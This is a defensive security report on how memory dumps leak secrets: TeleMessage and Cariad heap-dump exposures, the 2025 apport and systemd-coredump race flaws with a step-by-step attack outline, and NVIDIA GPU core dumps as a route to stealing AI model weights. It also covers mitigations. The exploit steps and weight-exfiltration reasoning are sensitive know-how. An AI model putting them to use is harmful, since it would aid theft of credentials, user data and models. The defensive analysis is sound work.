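Lee and Cox called some of the numbers on the list, and one person who answered confirmed the name and employer. This check matters because much of the public analysis comes from people close to the publication of the files. Distributed Denial of Secrets (DDoSecrets), a group that publishes leaked data, released 410 gigabytes of the dumps on 19 May. In *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server*, Lee (2025) discloses that he is a member of the group. DDoSecrets gives the files only to journalists and researchers because of the amount of personal information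 in them.

A second hacker broke in on 5 May and downloaded a large cache of files. TeleMessage suspended the service, and Senator Ron Wyden asked the Justice Department to investigate.

### How the flaw was catalogued

The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48927 on 28 May 2025. NIST's *CVE-2025-48927 Detail*, its page in the US government's vulnerability database, says that a TeleMessage service exposed a heap-dump address and that attackers had exploited it that month. MITRE classed the flaw as an insecure default setting. A companion entry, CVE-2025-48928, covers an exposed core dump file, a type of weakness that MITRE lists as CWE-528.

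MITRE's *CVE-2025-48927* (2025) rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10. That seems low given that the file contained working passwords. In *Checking the Scope of CVE-2025-48927*, written for the security company GreyNoise, h0wdy (2025) considers the flaw severe because it is so easy to exploit and the data is so sensitive.

On 1 July the US cyber agency CISA added both entries to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It gave federal agencies until 22 July to apply the vendor's fixes, or to stop using the product if there were none. Customers could not have fixed the fault themselves because it was on TeleMessage's server, and TeleMessage had suspended the service eight weeks before the listing.

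### Default settings and how to close the address

Whether a heap-dump address is open depends partly on the software's age. *Signal App Clone ‘TeleMessage’ Vulnerability Exploit Could Expose Passwords* (Apostol, 2025) blames an outdated configuration at TeleMessage and notes that newer versions of Spring Boot disable the address by default. Before version 3.5, a single setting could turn it on, and an engineer might do that to investigate a fault and forget to reverse it. Flüpke and Kreil say that Volkswagen forgot to disable the address, which would fit either an old default or a setting someone left on.

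Version 3.5 requires two settings, one to publish the address and another to allow access to it. According to luvstudy, a Korean developer's blog that summarises the release notes, the change is meant to reduce leaks caused by misconfiguration.

A login is a separate safeguard that can also fail. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-40976* describes a flaw in Spring Boot 4.0.0 to 4.0.5 that could let anyone reach every Actuator address without permission. It affected only programs that relied on the framework's default security and met certain other conditions, and version 4.0.6 fixed it. The 3.5 change gave some protection even where the login failed, because the heap dump should have stayed off unless the operator had enabled it.

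Operators may not know they have such an address, because it can come with software they did not write. GitLab's *Zipkin Server vulnerable to Insecure Resource Initialization through its /heapdump endpoint* reports a similar problem in Zipkin, a tool for tracing requests through large systems.

h0wdy considers the simplest fix to be blocking outside access to every Actuator endpoint except the two that give basic health and version information. Engineers who need heap dumps can still request them from inside the network, using a login with a password that is hard to guess. *Java Spring Boot "heapdump" scans*, a note of 27 July 2026, describes automated requests for heap dumps that try "admin" as both username and password. Scanning for Actuator is common, and GreyNoise saw 2,006 IP addresses doing it in the 90 days to 14 July 2025. An operator who finds an exposed heap dump endpoint therefore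 has good reason to assume that a stranger has a copy of the dump, and to replace every credential the program had loaded.

### Credentials in the dump, or the data itself

The harm at Cariad came from credentials in the memory dump. They took up only a few lines of text but gave access to 9.5 terabytes of stored data, which had never all been in the application's memory at once. How much someone can take this way depends on what the credentials permit and how long they remain valid. Cariad could have limited the loss by using credentials that expired within hours or could read only a small part of the store, and it could end the access by revoking them.

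TeleMessage's dumps contained users' messages, which a company cannot revoke once someone has copied them. Each dump caught only what was passing through the server at that moment. The hacker made up for this by downloading dumps repeatedly, but the records that Lee thought worth keeping still came to only 2.7 gigabytes, less than 1 per cent of the files. Encryption would have protected the messages better than any limit on downloads. Lee found many messages from a group of senior Washington police officers in the dumps but could not read any of them, because they were still encrypted when the server handled them.

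An AI company could lose a model's weights in either of these ways. A Java program that passes requests to a model server would not normally have the weights in its heap, but it might have a password for the storage where the company keeps them. If the exposed dumps came from the model server itself, downloading them repeatedly would work better than it did at TeleMessage, because weights stay the same while a model is in service and a thief could assemble them from partial dumps made at different times.

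## Linux core dumps: two flaws of 2025 and the settings that keep memory out

At Cariad and TeleMessage, anyone who could reach the right web address could get the memory file. A Linux core dump normally stays on the machine at first, where software controls which users may read it. In May 2025 the security company Qualys published attacks that bypassed this control on several common versions of Linux, letting an ordinary user read memory from programs running with administrative rights. An operator can limit the damage from such flaws by keeping secrets out of dumps, but the available settings either leave engineers with no dump at all or miss some copies of the secret.

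### From the fatal signal to the stored file

A core dump starts with a signal, a short notice that the kernel delivers to a process. Some signals end the process and save its memory unless the program has arranged otherwise. The kernel sends one of these when a program tries to read an invalid address, but users can also send them to programs they have started. An attacker can therefore get a dump from a program that has no bug.

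The kernel next reads a one-line setting, the core pattern. If the line gives a file name, the kernel writes the dump to that file. By default, the file is named "core" and goes in the process's working folder. If the line begins with a vertical bar, it names a handler, and the kernel starts the handler and streams the dump to it. Handlers are probably the more common method now, as Brauner (2025) notes in *coredump*, a set of changes to the Linux kernel. Ubuntu's handler is apport, while Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 use systemd-coredump.

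The handler runs as root, the administrator account. It also has to find out which program crashed, who started it and what rights it had. It looks these up by process number in /proc, a directory where the kernel publishes details of every process. It then stores the dump and sets the file's permissions. Users may generally read the dumps of their own programs.

Some programs run with more rights than the user who starts them. One is unix_chkpwd, which has to read the file of password hashes to check a user's password. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and a thief can test guesses against it on another machine. Any user may start unix_chkpwd, but only root should be able to open its dump.

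### Dumps from containers

The core pattern applies to the whole machine, including every container on it. If the pattern is a file name, the kernel looks up the path inside the crashed program's container, so the dump stays there and may disappear with the container. If the pattern names a handler, the kernel starts the handler outside the container, and the dump usually lands on the host's disk. A company that runs a model server in a container on someone else's machine may then be unable to access the dump, while the host's administrators can.

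Apport can also send a dump back into the container it came from, if a program there is waiting to receive it. One of the two flaws was in this feature.

### The flaws in apport and systemd-coredump

Qualys' *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025) describes a race condition that affected both handlers. The kernel identifies a process by a number, which a new process can take over once the old one has gone. The attack depended on making that happen at the right moment:

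1. The attacker starts a privileged program such as unix_chkpwd and crashes it while it has password hashes in memory.
2. The kernel starts the handler and begins to pass it the dump.
3. Before the handler looks up the crashed process, the attacker kills what remains of it and gets a harmless process to take its number.
4. The handler examines the harmless process and lets the attacker read the dump of the privileged one.

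Researchers had published attacks based on this kind of race several times since 2015, and apport's developers had added checks to detect a replaced process. But apport determined whether to send a dump into a container before it ran those checks. Qualys used a replacement process inside a container that it controlled, and apport sent the dump there (CVE-2025-5054). Qualys also found that one of the checks, which compared the start times of the process and the handler, gave no real protection.

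Systemd-coredump had no defence against the race (CVE-2025-4598). Until December 2022, it let users read the dumps of privileged programs they had started, even without winning a race. The fix made the handler check the crashed program's privileges, but it looked them up by process ID, and an attacker could change which process that ID referred to.

Qualys recovered password hashes from unix_chkpwd with both handlers. Its attack on apport almost always produced some hashes and occasionally the whole file of them, and an attacker who missed the one they wanted could run it again. The attack killed the process early, so only about the first 64 kilobytes of the dump got through, but unix_chkpwd was small enough for its secrets to fall within that portion.

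While preparing the report, Qualys found a second way to attack systemd-coredump. The kernel keeps a "dumpable" flag for each process that shows whether access to its dump should be restricted, but systemd-coredump did not check it. Some services run as root, start a copy of themselves for a user, and then reduce the copy's privileges to that user's. The copy's memory can still contain data that the root service had loaded. An attacker could crash such a copy and read that data from its dump.

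Qualys used this method on the SSH remote-login service, among others, and obtained half of the private key that proves the server's identity to people connecting to it. It also recovered password hashes and other users' scheduled tasks. Qualys wrote that others could certainly improve the attack and extract more secrets from other services. These tests prove that private key material can reach an unauthorised reader through a core dump, but they don't show that a thief has used this route.

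### Which systems were affected

Qualys demonstrated its attacks on Ubuntu 24.04 and Fedora 40 and 41. In a shorter announcement, Qualys (2025) lists systemd-coredump as the default handler on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10. TechNadu's *Critical Information Disclosure Vulnerabilities Detected in Apport and Systemd-coredump* reports that the apport flaw went back to Ubuntu 16.04. Ubuntu's default installation did not have the systemd flaw because it uses apport instead of systemd-coredump.

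Both flaws have a medium severity score of 4.7 out of 10. Galland (2025) explains in *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*, Ubuntu's notice to its users, that the attack is complex and requires local access. Even on a server that only a few trusted engineers log in to, an intruder can get that access by taking over a web application. The intruder can then run programs on the server, usually with few rights, and could use these flaws to get more.

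CIQ, which sells a hardened version of Rocky Linux, demonstrated an attack that compromised the ordinary version 9.6 in under five seconds and cracked weak passwords immediately. It also reported that Enterprise Linux 9, the family that includes Red Hat's version and Rocky Linux, still had no fix more than two months after the disclosure. CIQ has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but its working demonstration on an unpatched system shows that an attack described as "high complexity" can be easy to run once someone has written it.

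### The fixes and the new way to hand over a dump

The fix requires handlers to check the dumpable flag before they let an ordinary user read a dump. It also lets the kernel give the handler a process handle, which stays tied to the crashed process even if another process takes its process ID, so the handler can detect a replacement. Process handles for dumps became part of Linux 6.16, and Brauner adapted the change for older kernels, back to version 5.4. On 2 June, van der Waa (2025) reported in *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* that the adapted fixes covered every stable kernel series.

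Administrators who could not update the handler immediately could configure the kernel not to dump privileged programs. Qualys recommended this only as a temporary measure, since it also prevents anyone from analysing genuine crashes in those programs.

Brauner had meanwhile been working on a larger change. Under the existing method, the kernel starts a new handler for each crash with full privileges, which the handler must then drop carefully. Under the new method, a crashing process connects through a socket, a communication channel, to a permanent dump server that can run with fewer privileges. The kernel gives the server a process handle and marks each dump as ordinary or sensitive, and the server should let only privileged users read the sensitive ones.

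Torvalds merged the dump socket into Linux 6.16. The server can also forward dumps to a container, and Brauner suggests that each user could eventually have a separate server with only that user's rights. Brauner's *coredump* describes a later change that lets the server control how the kernel processes each dump. These changes make it harder to give a dump to the wrong person, but an authorised reader still gets every secret in it.

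### Settings that stop or shrink the dump

The oldest control is a limit on the size of the dump. A limit of zero stops the kernel from writing a core file, but the kernel ignores the limit when it passes the dump to a handler. The kernel can pass on the limit as well, but the handler may not apply it. Programmers can easily overlook this. In a discussion about a mathematics library that could crash a program and leave the program's secrets in a dump, one participant argued that a security-sensitive program could easily turn dumps off with the size limit. McVittie (2019), in *Asserts considered harmful (or GMP spills its sensitive information)*, pointed out that this would not work on systems with a handler.

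A small limit above zero is not safe either, because it cuts off the end of the file and the secret may be near the beginning. The attack on apport got only the first part of a dump, and that part contained the password hashes.

McVittie's alternative is for the program to mark itself as non-dumpable. The kernel then skips the dump, whatever the size limit. This is the most complete protection against core dumps, but it leaves engineers with no memory to examine after a crash. Brauner recommends it for the dump server, which handles other programs' memory. It also suits a login server that signs tokens, if its operator can diagnose most faults from its logs.

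The flag only controls dumps of that one process. The process's memory can still appear in a kernel dump of the whole machine or in a snapshot of the virtual machine it runs in. *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation* (Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, 2004) notes that virtual-machine software can write a guest's entire memory to disk without notifying the guest. A program inside the guest can't prevent this, which matters to anyone who rents machines from a cloud company.

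Linux can also leave some types of memory out of a core dump. According to the Linux man-pages, the default filter includes memory that the program has allocated for itself and generally excludes memory that mirrors a file on disk. A debugger can usually read those contents from the file itself.

Whether a core dump includes a model server's weights depends on how the server loads them. If the server maps an unencrypted weight file into memory and only reads from it, the default filter leaves the weights out. If the operator encrypts the file, which is good practice, the server has to decrypt the weights and will usually put them in memory of its own, which the filter includes. Encrypting the file can therefore add the weights to the dump. The filter also has separate settings for huge pages, large blocks of memory that programs with a lot of data often use, so an engineer has to check the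 actual server and not rely on the defaults.

The filter can't separate a key from other data of the same type. If the operator excludes all the memory the program has allocated for itself, the dump will probably omit the key, but also most of what an engineer wants to see.

### Excluding one region

Since Linux 3.4, a program can exclude a specific range of memory from its core dump with the MADV_DONTDUMP option. Kerrisk (2012) documented that this option overrides the filter on memory types, so the marked range stays out even if an administrator sets the filter to include all memory of that type. The patches that introduced it (*core dump*) were meant to reduce file size, not to protect secrets. A program that runs a virtual machine contains all of the guest's memory, and its developers wanted to leave that memory out of the program's dump.

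Weights are a similar case. They fill large blocks of memory, and the server tracks their locations, so it can mark each block when allocating it. It must also mark any temporary copies it makes while decrypting the weights or converting them to another number format. These Linux options cover only the host's memory, so GPU memory needs its own settings.

A program can get stronger protection by requesting secret memory with the memfd_secret system call. The kernel removes the region from its own map of memory, so most kernel code can't read it by accident, and a kernel flaw is harder to exploit to steal its contents. According to Arch Linux's copy of the Linux manual page, *memfd_secret(2)*, the region never goes to swap space on disk, and the machine cannot hibernate while any program has such a region open. The source code in *mm/secretmem.c* (Rapoport, 2021) also marks the region for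 exclusion from core dumps and overwrites it with zeros when the program releases it. The feature arrived in Linux 5.14 and has been available by default since version 6.5.

Secret memory suits a 32-byte key much better than hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Because of its protection, the kernel cannot read or write it on a program's behalf, so a program can't load a key into it directly from a file or the network. The program has to receive the key in ordinary memory, copy it across and then erase the first copy. Storing weights there would cause the same problem on a larger scale, because the GPU could not fetch them directly from that memory, as it normally would. Secret memory also counts towards the limit on how much memory a program may lock in place.

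Windows offers broadly similar controls. An administrator can choose a smaller type of dump, and a program can register a block of memory to leave out of error reports. Windows has also had permission problems. *Scrash* (Broadwell, Harren and Sastry, 2003) describes how its old crash-reporting tool, Dr. Watson, kept detailed reports in a folder that every user of the machine could read, so an attacker would not have needed to exploit a race condition to get them.

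### A key in more than one place

Suppose the login server stores its signing key on a separate memory page and marks that page with MADV_DONTDUMP. At start-up, the server reads the key from a file as text and passes it to a cryptographic library. The library makes its own binary copy of the key, which it uses for every signature. Weeks later, an unrelated fault in the server causes a crash.

| Where the key has been | Does the core dump include it? |
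|---|---|
| The server's marked page | No |
| The buffer that received the text of the file | Yes, unless the server has wiped or reused the buffer |
| The library's own copy | Yes |
| The stack of a thread that was signing | Possibly, in whole or in part |
| The kernel's buffers | No, but a kernel dump could |

The exclusion worked as the manual page describes, but the dump still contains the library's copy of the key. An engineer who checks only that the marked page is missing will wrongly conclude that the dump is safe to move. Secret memory would not have helped, since it would have protected only the server's copy.

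A copy like this is one way a key can end up in a dump that should omit keys. There is no evidence that this happened at Microsoft, which found no dump containing its stolen key.

Chow and colleagues showed how common such copies were. They ran Linux on a simulated computer that tagged a password as it entered the system and then tagged everything the software copied or computed from it. In one test, they submitted a password through a web form to the Apache web server, which passed it to a small Perl program that did nothing with it. After the program finished, full copies of the password remained in the kernel's network and pipe buffers, in Apache's input and output buffers, and in a Perl input buffer and two Perl strings.

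The programmers often had no reason to suspect that they were making copies. In the Mozilla browser, code that only needed to compare two pieces of text first copied one into newly allocated memory. The text editor Emacs came with advice for programmers on erasing a password after use, but following it would have left copies elsewhere in Emacs. Some copies were stored in other forms, such as the codes a keyboard sends for each key, so a search for the password's letters would have missed them.

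These programs are more than twenty years old, and their developers may have fixed the specific faults. The cause remains because programs still depend on libraries and system software that other people wrote. To exclude a secret by address, a programmer has to know every address where it has been stored.

### Wiping memory after use

Overwriting each copy of a secret after use leaves fewer copies to find, but the overwriting can fail even when the programmer has written code for it. Chow and colleagues cite a problem that affected Microsoft, Borland and GNU compilers. To speed up the program, the compiler removed instructions whose results were never used, including those that overwrote memory the program would not read again. Several cryptographic libraries by experienced programmers had this fault.

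Without a wipe, old data can survive in memory for weeks. In *Shredding Your Garbage*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues filled 64 megabytes of memory on Linux machines with recognisable 20-byte stamps, released the memory and counted the remaining stamps every day. They used a different method to leave stamps in the memory of a Windows machine. Between 2 and 4 megabytes remained immediately after the test program ended, and between 23 kilobytes and 3 megabytes remained after two weeks of normal work. The machine with the least left, a Linux server, still had about 7 kilobytes after four weeks, enough for hundreds of keys. Much of this data was in gaps that new data never filled.

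Their remedy was to have the system wipe memory whenever a program releases it. This needed no changes to applications and slowed most workloads by about 1 per cent. Data usually stayed in memory for no more than 1.35 times the minimum, which is the time between a program first writing the data and last reading it. Without wiping, data stayed until other data overwrote it, which commonly took 10 to 100 times the minimum.

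In the login server, automatic wiping would have removed the text buffer once the server released it, but the library's copy would remain because the library needs it for the next signature. Some programs also release little memory until they exit. In some of the workloads that Chow and colleagues tested, programs released less than 10 per cent of what they had allocated. Wiping is therefore useful for passwords and temporary copies, but it can't remove a signing key or weights that the program is still using when it crashes.

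### What redaction costs the engineer

Another approach is to clean the dump after the crash, before anyone sends it elsewhere. This requires identifying which parts are secret. The Scrash system of Broadwell and colleagues did this using the program's source code. A developer marked the variables where sensitive data entered, and an analysis tool worked out where else the data might go. Scrash then rebuilt the program to keep all those variables in a separate region of memory, which a cleaner erased from the dump. In a test, Broadwell and colleagues crashed an SSH client that had a password in memory, and the cleaned dump contained no copy of the password.

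Scrash would have found more copies of the secret in the login server than a programmer marking one page. But it couldn't move variables inside libraries that came without source code, so the cryptographic library's copy could still have ended up in the dump. Broadwell and colleagues proposed rebuilding the libraries with Scrash too, but their prototype did not do this.

Scrash had a modest effect on speed. Copying a 100-megabyte file with an SSH tool took 6 per cent longer with its better method of storing sensitive variables, and 33 per cent longer with its first method. It had a much larger effect on the information left for debugging. In the SSH client test, the developers chose to treat everything the user typed as sensitive, and the analysis marked 97.8 per cent of the program's own requests for memory as possibly containing sensitive data. Broadwell and colleagues argued that the remaining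 data, which described the state of the connection, was more useful for debugging anyway. That may be true of many faults, but not of one triggered by a particular typed character.

Developers can recover some of that value by revealing selected facts, such as a password's length but not its contents, though each fact also helps a thief a little. Even if developers withhold these facts, the dump may reveal the password's length through the positions of neighbouring data, or show which branch the program took after testing the first letter.

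*Desensitization* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that keeps the kinds of data engineers commonly use to diagnose crashes and replaces the rest with zeros, without trying to identify secrets. It keeps, for example, pointers, which are numbers that refer to other places in memory, and the records that show how the program divided its memory into blocks. The tool works without source code, so it treats a library's unexpected copy of a key like any other data. Random key bytes rarely look like valid pointers, so the tool should remove most such copies.

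They tested it on 13,390 crash reports from real programs and one security-competition exercise. On average, it removed 80.9 per cent of the non-zero bytes from core dumps and 49.0 per cent from minidumps, which contain less unnecessary data to begin with. It took less than 15 seconds per crash. Analysis of the call stack, the record of which functions had called which, gave the same result before and after cleaning. Firefox's crash-analysis service put the original and cleaned reports in the same group.

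This is good evidence that engineers can sort crashes without seeing most of the memory, but weaker evidence that they can explain new faults, which is harder than matching a crash to a known group. If a model server crashed because one number in a table was wrong, the cleaned dump might show where the server failed but have a zero in place of the number. The percentage of bytes removed also doesn't measure safety, because a key is tiny and could be in the non-zero data that remains, which was almost a fifth of the original in the average cleaned core dump.

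### Encrypting the dump

An operator who needs complete dumps can encrypt them. The kernel streams the dump to the handler, so the handler could encrypt each part before writing it to disk. It would encrypt with a public key, and the private key needed to decrypt the dump would stay on another system or in an HSM. Backup software and support tools on the server would then copy only ciphertext, and an ordinary user who gained access to the stored file through a flaw like those of 2025 would also get only ciphertext. However, the handler would have to encrypt the dump before giving anyone access, because apport's flaw exposed the stream itself.

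Encryption does not protect the dump from someone who already has root access when the program crashes, because they can replace the handler or read the program's memory directly. It only delays exposure to the engineers, who have to decrypt the file to use it, and from then on the secrets are readable on whatever machine they use.

The operator therefore has to control decryption as strictly as access to production. If an intruder used an engineer's account, as Microsoft suspects happened when its key was stolen, encryption would help only if that account could not decrypt the files.

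## NVIDIA GPU core dumps: what a failing model server writes to disk

The Linux settings do not cover GPU memory, where a model server keeps the weights while it answers requests. NVIDIA's GPU core dumps can save that memory after a fault. They are off by default and impractically big for a large model, but a few ordinary mistakes can still produce a full dump. Some operators also save GPU memory on purpose so a model server can restart faster, and those files can contain every weight.

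### Where the weights are while a model runs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so the server divides the weights among several. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Abdulwahhab and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Dynamo, NVIDIA's open-source software for running model servers on large clusters. At start-up, each worker process loads its share of the weights into GPU memory and prepares the routines the GPU will run. It then reserves the remaining memory for a cache of intermediate results from requests in progress.

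Unlike the cache, the weights do not change with each request. They are also the same on every server that runs the same model in the same layout, so the third GPU in one machine holds the same share of the weights as the third GPU in another. A thief could therefore combine dumps taken at different times and from different machines.

Main memory may contain another copy of the weights, because Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory. A restarting server can load the weight file from there. If the operator encrypts the file, this copy is encrypted too.

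### From a bad memory access to a file

The usual trigger for a GPU core dump is an illegal memory access, in which a routine on the GPU tries to use an address outside the memory it has been given. Kaichao You's guide for vLLM developers and NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB*, the manual for the company's GPU debugger, describe what happens next:

1. The GPU hardware raises an exception and passes it to the driver, the software through which programs use the GPU.
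2. If GPU core dumps are off, the driver marks the program's context, meaning its memory and state on that GPU, as unusable. The program gets an error the next time it calls the GPU, and the driver writes no file.
3. If they are on, the driver collects the state of the GPU's processors and writes it to a file, along with the GPU's memory. The server may appear frozen until this finishes.
4. The driver then aborts the process on the main processor. Linux treats this as a crash and may write an ordinary core dump as well.

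One fault can therefore produce two files with different secrets. The GPU core dump may contain weights. The Linux core dump contains the main memory of the same process, which is more likely than GPU memory to hold a decryption key.

By default, the GPU core dump goes in the program's working folder, under a name ending in ".nvcudmp". NVIDIA's reference for programmers lists a different default name, beginning with "core.cuda", so an operator searching disks for stray dumps should look for both. Anyone with the file can open it in NVIDIA's debugger on a computer without a GPU.

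An engineer can also dump a server that has not crashed. They can write to a pipe, a channel between programs, which the driver creates only if someone enabled this option before the server started. They can also attach the debugger and request a dump. In a Docker container, attaching the debugger requires a permission to inspect other processes, which an operator has to grant explicitly, according to an earlier edition of NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB*. If operators withhold this permission from production containers, people working inside them cannot use the debugger to dump the server.

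### What the file includes

Once someone turns GPU core dumps on, the default is to save all the memory the driver can reach. NVIDIA provides flags that change this:

| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| skip_global_memory | Leaves out the GPU's main memory, where the weights are |
| skip_shared_memory, skip_local_memory, skip_constbank_memory | Leave out smaller areas that GPU routines use while running |
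| faulted_contexts_only | Saves only the contexts in which an exception occurred |
| gzip_compress | Compresses the file but removes nothing from it |
| skip_abort | Lets the process continue, so no Linux core dump follows |
| log_only | Writes no dump and only logs the type and place of the error |

The last is a recent addition, and it suits a production server best because it creates no memory image. An engineer still learns which routine failed and where.

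The first flag matters most for weights, and NVIDIA describes it in two ways. According to the debugger manual, it leaves out global memory. The programmers' reference limits it to global data "that does not belong to any context". A server's weights normally do belong to a context, so this could be read to mean that the flag doesn't leave them out. A log that You published supports the manual. The test program had an array in GPU memory, but the driver reported writing 0 bytes of global memory when all the memory flags were set. An operator can repeat this check by turning on progress messages and reading the same line.

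### Why a policy written in code can fail

Suppose an AI company, as a safeguard, has its model server call the driver at start-up to turn GPU core dumps off. Months later, an engineer investigating a crash adds an environment variable to the container's launch settings to turn them on, and forgets to remove it.

According to NVIDIA's programmers' reference, *Coredump Attributes Control API*, environment variables set before CUDA starts permanently override anything the program sets through the API's functions. (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs.) NVIDIA chose this order to avoid changing the behaviour of programs whose users already relied on the variables. A reviewer at the AI company can therefore read the server's code, find the setting that disables dumps and wrongly conclude that dumps are off.

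Each environment variable appears to override only its own setting. If the engineer's variable only turns dumps on, any flags the server has set to leave memory out of them should still apply. A server is therefore better protected if it sets those flags as well as turning dumps off, unless someone has also set the flags in the environment.

Under the same rule, whoever controls the launch settings can set the variable to "off" and prevent the server's code from turning dumps on through the driver's functions. But a program can change its own environment before it loads CUDA. A short Python script in *Cuda core dump does not work properly when many device assert happens*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, does this by setting four of the variables before it loads the PyTorch machine-learning library.

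A company that wants to enforce the policy should therefore check the settings in force. The driver lets a program read them back, so the server could refuse to decrypt any weights while dumps are on. A program can also give the driver one function to run when a dump begins, before the driver collects any data, and another to run when the dump is complete. The server could use these functions to log every dump, so a record remains if someone deletes the dump file.

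Each call that sets the flags replaces all the flags set earlier, so a later call can undo the protection. If the server sets flags to leave out GPU memory and a library it loads later sets only the compression flag, the next dump will contain the memory again.

AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators have their own debugging tools. An operator who moves a model to one of them should check whether dumps are on and whether any of NVIDIA's flags has an equivalent.

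### The vLLM project's advice

You's guide of August 2025 leaves GPU memory out of the dump and writes the file to persistent storage. It also advises against using GPU core dumps in production, because the driver's extra checks slow down GPU routines, and recommends turning them on only once engineers can reliably reproduce an error.

You's stated reasons for this advice are practical rather than about security, but following it also protects the weights. The dump is small, contains none of the model and comes from a test. Persistent storage would be a poor place for a full dump, but a dump without memory is much less risky to keep there.

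With the recommended settings, Linux may still write a second core dump, containing the process's main memory. The settings omit skip_abort because You's experiments showed that this flag could let the program ignore the error and continue with corrupted data. Without the flag, the driver aborts the process, which can trigger the second dump. According to You, this file contained little of use for debugging, but it could contain the decryption key, and none of the flags for GPU memory affect it. An operator who uses these settings should also use the Linux controls, such as marking the process as non-dumpable.

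*Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, a sequel, covers routines that never finish. A hang raises no exception, so the driver doesn't make a dump automatically. To get one, the user enables the pipe before starting the program and writes to it when the program freezes. In the paper's example, the dump took less than a second and identified the line of code that was looping.

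This technique is hard to reconcile with the advice to wait until an error is reproducible. You reports using it with the sequel's other method, which traces a GPU routine back to its source code, to find a hard-to-reproduce hang that came from an example in an NVIDIA code library. To catch a rare hang on a live server, an engineer has to enable the pipe beforehand and perhaps leave it enabled for weeks. During that time, anyone who can write to the pipe can make the server save a dump, and the flags determine whether that dump contains weights.

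### Could someone make a full dump by accident?

Weights will probably seldom leak this way, because someone has to turn the feature on, the published advice is to leave memory out of the dump, and a full dump can run to hundreds of gigabytes. The forum poster with the Python script also complained that the driver sometimes produced no file. No confirmed theft of weights through a GPU core dump appears to be public.

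However, a full dump is easier to set up than a small one. An engineer can turn dumps on with one variable, but has to know about the flags to keep memory out of them. In another forum post, *Can cuda-gdb backtrace to a function in \*.cpp when debugging core file?*, umiswing describes turning on both GPU and Linux dumps in a shell start-up file and lists no flags. Settings in such a file apply to every program the user later starts from that shell. If one of those programs were a model server, its next illegal memory access would cause a full dump.

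A software upgrade might have the same effect. Older versions of CUDA had a single variable that made dumps "lightweight", meaning they left out memory. NVIDIA removed support for it in version 13.0. A launch script that still relies on it may now produce full dumps, although an operator would have to test this.

A bug in a small monitoring program could cause a model server to write a GPU core dump if the two share a GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS). When one program sharing the GPU this way triggers a GPU core dump, all the others fault too, and each one that has dumps turned on writes its own.

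The large size of a dump offers only limited protection. The driver can stream the dump to another program instead of writing it to a local disk, so the machine doesn't need room for the file. A disk that writes 2 gigabytes a second could store 125 gigabytes in about a minute. That delay might not be noticed, because a failed server in the Dynamo cluster typically took 3.5 minutes to return to service.

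An accidental full dump is most plausible where engineers debug a new model or new GPU code on the real weights. They have reason to turn dumps on, they see many illegal memory accesses, and their machines may be less protected than production. A ban on dumps that covers only production would miss these copies of the weights.

### How much one dump contains

A weight stored at 8 bits takes one byte, so a model with one trillion weights takes 1 terabyte. If the server divides it evenly among eight GPUs, each GPU has about 125 gigabytes of weights:

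1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte ÷ 8 GPUs = 125,000,000,000 bytes per GPU

This seems realistic given measurements by Saereesitthipitak and colleagues, who ran four models on eight GPUs each. The weights took between 8 and 124 gibibytes per GPU. The upper figure is about 133 gigabytes per GPU, or slightly more than 1 terabyte across all eight. A full dump would be larger because it would also include the cache, which contains data derived from users' messages.

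A thief needs the weights from all eight GPUs to have the whole model. If each GPU has its own worker process, an illegal memory access on one GPU directly causes a dump of only that GPU's share. However, GPUs that work together often map each other's memory, and when the program on one GPU exits, its mapped memory becomes invalid. If another GPU then tries to use that memory, this causes another illegal memory access (You). One fault could therefore lead to several dumps.

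Suppose instead that every failure produces one full dump and is equally likely to occur on any of the eight GPUs. A thief who collects these dumps gets a new share from the first one, but later dumps increasingly repeat shares that the thief already has. When *k* shares are still missing, the next dump supplies one of them with probability *k*/8, so the thief needs 8/*k* more dumps on average to get it. Adding these up gives the expected total:

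8/8 + 8/7 + 8/6 + … + 8/1 ≈ 22 dumps

A few dumps would therefore be unlikely to expose a whole model, but a folder where dumps from many servers accumulate for months might. Whether a thief could rebuild a working model from the collected bytes depends on what the files reveal about the model's structure.

A 32-byte decryption key is about one four-billionth the size of one GPU's share of the weights, but a thief who has both the key and the encrypted weight file can recover the entire model.

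| What the thief has | Secret in the file | What else the thief needs to get all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full dump of one GPU | About 125 GB of weights | Dumps of the other seven GPUs |
| Full dumps of all eight GPUs | 1 TB of weights | Nothing |
| GPU core dump without memory | No weights | Another source |
| Linux core dump of the server | Possibly a 32-byte key | The encrypted weight file |

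The size of the stolen data also affects the chance of catching the thief. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, 125 gigabytes takes about 17 minutes to copy and 1 terabyte takes more than two hours. Software that monitors for large transfers could detect either. It would not detect the copying of a 32-byte decryption key, and the later download of the encrypted file might resemble an ordinary server start. A model server needs the key only while it loads the weights, so the operator can reduce this risk by having the server erase the key afterward. A login server cannot do the same with its signing key. Finding every copy of the key to erase is difficult, as it is with passwords on Linux.

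### How often servers fail, and which failures leave a dump

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, recorded every incident in 778,135 training jobs over three months at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The table shows some of the incident types. For each type, the last column applies You's account of what triggers a dump.

| Incident | Number | Share of all incidents | Automatic GPU core dump, if turned on? |
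|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA error | 19,968 | 36.1% | Usually for an illegal memory access; not for hardware or driver-call errors |
| Main memory exhausted | 5,567 | 10.1% | No |
| Job hang | 5,506 | 9.9% | No, but an engineer can trigger one |
| InfiniBand network error | 1,599 | 2.9% | No |
| Invalid number in the calculation | 148 | 0.3% | No |

CUDA errors were the most common type, at about one for every 39 jobs. The category is too broad to show how many would have produced a dump. For example, when a program runs out of GPU memory, the driver reports the error to the program without any exception on the GPU, so there is no dump.

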